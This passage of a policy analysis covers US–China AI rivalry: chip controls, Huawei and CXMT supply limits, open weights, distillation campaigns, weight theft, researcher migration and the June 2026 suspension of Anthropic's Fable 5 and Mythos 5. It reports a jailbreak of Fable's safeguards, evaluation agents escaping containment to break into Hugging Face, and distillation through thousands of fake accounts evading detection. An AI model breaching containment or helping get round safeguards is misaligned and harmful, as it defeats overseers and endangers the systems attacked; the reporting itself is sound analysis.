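Moonshot has been trying to avoid that outcome. It has looked for compute to rent in Europe, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. It had already run short of compute before the rule. It suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3, and in October it apologised for limiting how much customers could use an updated version.

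Larger companies have also warned of delays, but they have more ways to cope. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would probably slow development of its next model. The company expects little damage to its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models for customers and can do that on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*.

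Alibaba expects the shortage to slow its cloud revenue growth. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, forecast cloud growth of 30 to 45 per cent in the next financial year, returning to more than 50 per cent in 2028, and said the company might lower its target for building compute (HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* (2026)). He also said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head and would do most of its Qwen training on them in 2027 and 2028. On the same call, he said that Chinese computing power was "developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026)). Wu had reason to reassure investors, which makes his warning about 2027 and 2028 more credible.

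Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. They also make money from shopping, games and advertising. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek have no such income, the Hindustan Times reports, and must keep releasing models to raise the money to operate. A year without a new flagship could therefore put a small laboratory out of business, while Tencent would just have a worse model. If that happened, the controls might leave China with fewer, larger developers. An investor in Shanghai also expects that engineers could move to where the computing power is, and that some might leave the country.

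### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Huawei makes the most powerful Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. It planned to make about 750,000 of the latest, the Ascend 950, in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that the chip is about half as powerful as an H100. The planned output would then equal about 375,000 H100s, less than a third of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad.

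Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reaches nearly the same answer. It calculates that matching one Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is a little more than twice as powerful as an H100, takes 4.5 to 5.1 of the new Ascend chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it took about four. Huawei compares worst in training, which needs enormous amounts of calculation. It is more competitive in running finished models, where memory speed often sets the limit, and this fits Tencent's experience.

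Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. This takes more electricity, but China has plenty of it. Huawei cannot so easily make up for a shortage of chips. Its supplier, the Chinese foundry SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and expands slowly. CNAS estimates that only 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, so SMIC has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

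Memory is the other bottleneck. American rules bar Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is trying to replace them. It has started to make HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, although CXMT is reportedly testing production of a newer version. CXMT has plenty of money, having made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its profits from ordinary memory may give it a reason not to switch its factories to a product that mostly fails.

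These limits explain why Chinese production could grow quickly and still fall behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, in what it called a very aggressive scenario, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's would grow faster. China does not need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to train a frontier model, but it does need enough chips in one place that work together reliably for weeks.

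DeepSeek is testing whether Huawei's chips can support frontier training. An earlier attempt to train on them delayed its model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. If V5 comes close to the best American models, it will show that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier training, though not that China has enough of them. Alibaba's next Qwen model will provide similar evidence about T-Head's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out.

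### Whether selling chips would keep China dependent

Huang argues that China should keep relying on American technology instead of developing chips that the United States cannot control. On this view, strict controls push Chinese companies toward Huawei, and the United States gives up leverage. DeepSeek's move away from CUDA is some evidence for this, since each developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes them easier for the next one to use. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, agrees that tighter controls could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but she expects progress to "take a while".

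The strongest evidence against Huang's argument is that China has turned down the chips it was offered. After Trump approved sales of the H200, Beijing in effect blocked its import to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. It has also told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let some in to ease the shortage without coming to depend on American chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the congressional commission on China, says Chinese leaders believe that they "cannot" depend on "the democratic world's technologies". His commission favours tighter controls, but Beijing's decisions support him on this point.

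Selling chips would also shrink the American lead. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. If every American chipmaker sold comparable chips, China could obtain slightly more new compute than the United States. Because smugglers do get chips into China, the 31-fold lead is unrealistic, and selling would reduce the actual lead by less than the estimate implies. The estimate also assumes that China would buy as many chips as it was allowed to, which the H200 case makes doubtful.

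Huang has also said that China is "right behind us" in chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes this, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia and Chinese factories struggled to produce chips at scale. Huang's claim also weakens his argument that selling American chips to China would make it dependent on them. If Chinese chips were nearly as good, that dependence would not last long.

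Renting compute to Chinese companies through American cloud providers, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario, would give the United States more leverage than selling chips, because providers can cut off access, while a chip keeps working for years after its sale. But this leverage works only if China accepts the arrangement. AI Central argues that by repeatedly banning and allowing chip sales, Washington taught Chinese planners that they could not count on American supply. Beijing has more reason to limit its companies' reliance on American compute the more easily the United States can cut it off.

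## How models and know-how spread across borders

Chip controls can slow the training of a new model, but they do not stop a finished model, or the knowledge of how to build one, from leaving the country. Models and knowledge spread through open weights, distillation, theft, published papers, and researchers who move abroad.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights makes it available in every country at once. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online eleven days after announcing the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares that wait with four other releases. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days, while the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day the models were announced.

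Once model weights are published, nobody can recall them, because each download is a complete copy. As Commey points out, American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, and China's rules for public AI services do not apply to copies held abroad.

Outside developers also improve open models after release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official releases with versions that outside developers trained further. At every model size, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original on standard tests, and the gains were largest for small models. A safety test on the day of release may therefore understate what people will later do with the model.

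Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, while the smaller gpt-oss model fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have. Governments therefore have less control over who uses smaller models.

Jin and colleagues measured the spread of open models by counting papers, patents and forks, which are copies of a project that developers make on the code-sharing site GitHub in order to change it. American and Chinese developers took up the main open models at similar rates just after release, but growth levelled off earlier in the United States. Researchers in the two countries used or discussed Chinese open models in their papers about equally often. The study did not compare Chinese and American shares of downloads. Those shares are hard to interpret because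 one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same file every day.

US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that company lawyers would rather not name Chinese models, so patents understate how much American firms use them. That is plausible, but firms may also avoid building products on Chinese models, and the two explanations cannot be told apart from the patents alone. There is also a delay, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Few applications that mention DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, could have been published by the middle of 2026.

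### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Some reasons for releasing a model's weights are commercial and apply in any country. A release attracts developers who build tools around the model, undercuts a competitor's paid product and may make the model a standard. Meta promoted Llama by telling businesses that they could keep sensitive data on their own machines and run the largest version for about half the price of using GPT-4o.

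Chinese companies have two further reasons to release their models' weights. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on their own servers. And a company that is short of compute cannot serve the whole world, but it can let customers supply the chips. Moonshot, for example, had to suspend new subscriptions soon after it launched Kimi K3.

The Chinese state also encourages open models, although it now plans to limit foreign use of the best Chinese models. In the policy documents that Jin and colleagues analysed, officials linked open models to a larger community of developers, common technical standards and self-reliance. Chinese developers can keep building on weights they already hold without a foreign company's permission.

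If fear of losing foreign technology pushes Chinese developers towards open models, they should turn to them most around major US policy events. Jin and colleagues looked at GitHub activity around these events. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 14.3 per hundred projects linked to China and by 1.2 per hundred linked to the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute.

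The study reports only an association. Both governments were promoting open-source AI before the chip controls, and China's "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 already encouraged open innovation. The timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, because the first broad ones came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew developers everywhere into language models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese developers had a reason to work with open models regardless of their chip supply. American controls probably strengthened China's existing preference for open weights.

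### When withholding a model delays misuse

If Chinese companies publish models that are a few months behind the best American ones, an American company that keeps its weights secret may only drive users to a Chinese supplier. Commey built a mathematical model of when withholding weights gains time.

In the model, a developer has an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders. The developer can keep the system on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can find other ways to get a similar system. Opportunists use whatever is easy to obtain. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

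When the developer withholds its system, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, which they might steal, distil, buy from a reseller or download from a foreign competitor. Each group finds one at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A release at that point would add the same fraction of the system's usefulness for that group, because those who already had a substitute would gain nothing.

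Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers' potential gain would still depend on a release, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders'. For opportunists, who have almost no other source, the figure is close to 100 per cent. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster, which seems likely if the attacker is a state intelligence agency and the defender is a hospital. It can still be the right policy because it holds back the opportunists.

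The developer could instead give defenders a head start, which helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year, defenders have a 70 per cent chance of being ready first within a one-year window. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11 per cent, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it.

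Commey then added the benefits of wide access, the harm done by opportunists and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights, and tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, continued secrecy in 18 per cent and release with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. Secrecy was best in 8 per cent of cases under a narrower range of assumptions and in 32 per cent under a wider one. The result also depended heavily on how much harm opportunists did, with secrecy best in 2.5 per cent of the quarter of cases with the least harm and 38 per cent of the quarter with the most.

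The model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. It leaves out the event that matters most for competition between countries, which is a foreign company publishing a comparable AI model. Attackers, defenders and opportunists then all get a substitute on the same day, and withholding the American model no longer delays anyone who can run the foreign one.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions with leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff then completed the analysis with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The incident shows that a capable user can get around a refusal by switching models, but one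 case cannot show how often safeguards turn defenders away.

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long such a delay might last. The estimate does not measure λ, because a model that matches an older model's test scores may not be a good enough substitute for a particular attack. According to Commey, nobody has measured how much time attackers and defenders actually need.

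### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a rival can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers, and can also use the stronger model to mark the weaker one's work or write practice exercises for it.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can work with small amounts of data. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

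Distillation passes on selected skills rather than a leading model's full range, and the model that learns must already be capable. The o1 answers, for example, refined a model that Alibaba had already paid to train. In an April 2026 cable quoted in AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, the US State Department argued that secretly distilled models seem to perform comparably on some benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

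Distillation is also fast. Anthropic, which caught MiniMax collecting Claude's answers to train an upcoming model of its own, reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to the national security journal Just Security. Google described an operation that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the national security law publication Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax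 (more than 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

In an April memo, the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Hamit 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

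On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The security news site CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation the "core" of these companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement".

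Anthropic later made a different kind of accusation against Moonshot, claiming that it used fake accounts to send Claude nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot without telling those users, presented the answers as Kimi's, and then trained Kimi on the answers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the number of fake accounts at 5,380.

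The Chinese embassy in Washington called the July claims "entirely unfounded". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report in the state-run Global Times that in September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Moonshot had not replied publicly by the day after Kratsios accused it. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. Reuters reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

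### What outsiders can check

Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers distil American models, because Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers. The scale is much harder to confirm, because Anthropic's figures come from its own server records, which are not public. The company says it matched data about the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies sometimes saw the same actors. This kind of evidence is well suited to identifying who was responsible, but readers have to trust a company that competes with the accused and supports tighter export controls.

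The evidence for the claim about Kimi K3 and Fable is weaker. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers pointed out that the White House had published no evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Others doubted that Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities because the two models came out so close together. The short gap makes it unlikely that Fable supplied the basic abilities of a model that must have taken months to train. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, since MiniMax apparently needed only a day to switch to a new Claude.

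Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone could repeat such a test if the government explained how it worked. The results would need careful interpretation, because a Chinese model could pick up patterns from the large amount of American models' text now on the web, without its developer sending those models a request.

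None of this shows how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Even if all the accusations are true, the published figures do not establish that distillation is the "core" of anyone's strategy. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. Developers train a model's basic abilities on trillions of tokens, so 16 billion is a tiny amount for that purpose, but it is plenty for later refinement. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, by far the fewest, are 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai study.

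Companies can make distillation harder but probably cannot end it while they sell access to their models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers there offer access through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic has since improved detection, tightened identity checks and begun sharing information with competitors and the authorities. The delay to Z.ai's model suggests that these defences have some effect, but one company cannot solve the problem alone because developers can switch to other companies' models, as Moonshot did with Google's and Meta's. The Straits Times notes that to reach a deal, the two governments would have to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper and how to gather evidence of them.

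### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights would transfer all its abilities at once. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up one byte each, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in just over six hours.

No public case appears to involve a foreign state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the closest case, the Justice Department's 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case concerned the alleged theft of know-how by an insider rather than a hacker.

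The lack of a public case is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a thief would hide the theft and a company that discovered one might not announce it. The RAND experts whom Brundage cites do not think companies can yet keep out the best state hackers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an evaluation that was supposed to contain them, which also reflects badly on security inside a leading laboratory. Keeping intruders out is a different task from containing agents, but both depend on controlling what leaves the company's network.

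Some indirect evidence suggests that the accused Chinese companies had not stolen the models they were distilling. A developer with a copy of Claude's weights would not need thousands of fake accounts to query it. This does not rule out that an intelligence agency stole a model and kept it secret, though such an agency would also need enough chips to run it.

A model's weights are easier to guard than its answers in one respect, because few people need to handle the file. A developer can limit who has access to it and cap the amount of data that leaves its servers. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger security as its models become more capable. Such measures slow down the company's researchers, which is a disadvantage in a race, and they must stop every attempted theft.

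### Papers and people

Once a paper is published, people in any country can read it, whether or not it has a co-author there. Joint papers do show which countries' researchers work closely together, and so where they might share unpublished knowledge.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Large countries write many joint papers with everyone, so raw numbers can mislead. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, while Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but these made up 5 per cent of Italy's international papers and 15 per cent of Tunisia's. The researchers therefore compared the real numbers with those from randomised networks in which each country kept roughly the same number of partners and joint papers.

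American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time and cited each other more, but both counts fell further below what the countries' research output would predict. This gap had been widening since 2000, and the papers counted run only to 2021, so the chip controls of 2022 cannot have caused it. The gap shows that the two research communities were growing apart, but it doesn't show that knowledge was failing to cross the border.

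Other countries did not divide neatly into American and Chinese blocs. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. South Korea and Taiwan, which the American chip industry depends on, moved closer to China and away from the United States.

American AI also depends on researchers from China. Qian puts the share of leading US AI researchers who are of Chinese origin at 35.7 per cent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers had stayed in the United States (*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They started with a 2020 study of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying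 at American institutions in 2019.

Of the 13 who had left by 2025, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three were at institutions in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The share who stayed is close to the earlier norm. According to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

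The sample is only 100 people, so the true rate could easily be from about 79 to 92 per cent. More importantly, the study follows people who were already established in the United States in 2019, so it cannot show whether today's graduates will stay or whether new students will come. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer are coming. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

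One person can also matter more than the average suggests. One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. The company released Kimi K3 three years later. An American policymaker could see the same data as a success because 87 stayed, or as a serious failure because Yang left.

Governments can slow this movement but may harm themselves by doing so. The United States restricted Chinese students' visas from 2018 and brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Measures meant to keep know-how in the country can drive out the people who have it. Good salaries and ample compute are better ways to keep researchers. According to Qian, leading Chinese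 laboratories pay roughly an eighth of the American level, and their researchers have less freedom to try out ideas because compute is scarce.

### Which channels have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for open-weight release, because the files are public, anyone can test them, and the companies announce the release dates. It is next strongest for the movement of researchers, because their papers and employers are on public record and others can repeat the counts. But nobody has measured how much of any model's ability came from a researcher who moved. The evidence for distillation is weaker, because although Chinese papers prove that it happens, claims about its scale rest on private records held by interested parties. The evidence is weakest for theft of weights, since there are good reasons to think that companies are vulnerable but no public case of a stolen frontier model.

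Ranking these channels by importance could give a very different order. If distillation closes half the gap between Chinese and American models, it matters more at the frontier than ten returning researchers, even if one of them is Yang. One undetected theft could matter more than all the other channels combined. Open weights spread because companies choose to publish them, so a government that wanted to close this channel would have to restrain its own developers, and it would have no power over its rival's.

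## What happened when governments and companies cut off foreign access

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off any user. In June 2026 the US government used this power against foreigners for the first time, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. Within hours, both models were unavailable to everyone.

### Four days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

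Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

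On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. A person at Anthropic said the demand came in a call at 1 p.m., with no details of the threat.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, but its older models stayed available.

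### What each side gave as the reason

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had filed to go public and had a strong interest in showing that its product was safe. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

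Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the questions that network defenders normally ask. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that nobody could have used a similar trick to get something worse. Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of hacking, but it expects that someone will eventually find one.

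Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, but the next day David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

A second explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. But the two sides had already quarrelled over a related case. In *They screwed us* (2026), officials told Axios that they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when they learned that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. Anthropic's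 side says it cut off the customer, a telecommunications company, without any such threat. Press reports identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it with China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation of the order to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the department had evaluated the risks of the model's spread, and that such assessments happen at CAISI, its testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards, which had supposedly failed, and the improved ones, and called them extraordinarily strong.

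The jailbreak cannot explain the scope of the order. Barring foreigners would not have solved the problem, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The flaw in Fable's safeguards was also no reason to take Mythos 5 away from approved organisations, since Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards. Suspected Chinese access would explain why the order covered Mythos, but the government could have had Anthropic remove a suspicious customer, as it had before.

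The scope makes more sense if the government wanted time to prepare its own defences. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration until those defences were ready, and that other companies' models had not reached that level.

### How the order ended

Lutnick eased the order after two weeks. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved US organisations and kept discussing wider access with the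 government.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier works in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

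None of these measures separates foreigners from Americans, and foreign users got Fable 5 back on the same terms as everyone else. Either nationality was never the main concern, or officials concluded that Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported on the day the restrictions were lifted that it was unclear what had changed to address foreign access. Kessler did not describe the department's evaluation at his hearing, and the claim about a China-linked group still rested on unnamed sources.

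### Why a cloud service cannot easily check nationality

Anthropic says it switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A customer's account usually includes an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, but not citizenship, so the company's records might not distinguish a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco from an American colleague. Checking passports would not be enough in every case, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign.

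Business customers make this much harder. Many use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Once a company connects its software to Claude, thousands of its employees and customers may use the model without Anthropic accounts. The National Law Review lists internal tools, sales platforms, coding software and AI agents among the places where a model may be in use. Some of these switch to the newest version automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to.

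Suppose an American bank runs a help desk on Fable 5 and employs a Canadian analyst in New York and a contractor in India. Under the June order, the contractor's requests would be exports and the analyst's would be deemed exports to Canada. The bank would have to block both people from the help desk and from every other program that uses Fable 5.

With months to prepare, Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents and required business customers to check their own staff. That would have been a large burden for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The checks would also have been less effective against the networks that distil American models, which already open thousands of accounts under false identities, than against honest users.

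Restrictions based on company ownership are easier to apply. Anthropic bars the use of its products from within China, and in 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. It can check ownership once, when the account opens, without knowing anything about individual employees. The November 2026 rule on rented chips likewise depends on the company and its parent rather than the individual user.

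The simplest method is a list of approved customers. Anthropic used one in April, when it gave Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more US software companies. The aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. After foreign governments and businesses asked for access, the US government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including the disputed telecommunications company. A list is easy to enforce, but somebody has to vet each organisation, which gets harder as the list grows.

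| Measure | Who decided | Who can use the model | What the provider has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Anthropic, consulting US agencies | Listed organisations | Whether the customer is on the list |
| Anthropic's limits on China | Anthropic | Customers outside China without a Chinese majority owner | Location and ownership |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | US citizens and permanent residents, unless licensed | Every user's nationality and immigration status |
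| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small set of approved customers | Whether the customer is on the list |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Chinese ministries | Anyone, through an online service | Whether the model itself goes abroad |

### Whether access to a model is an export

The order also depended on a new reading of the law. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and these were still on its website in June.

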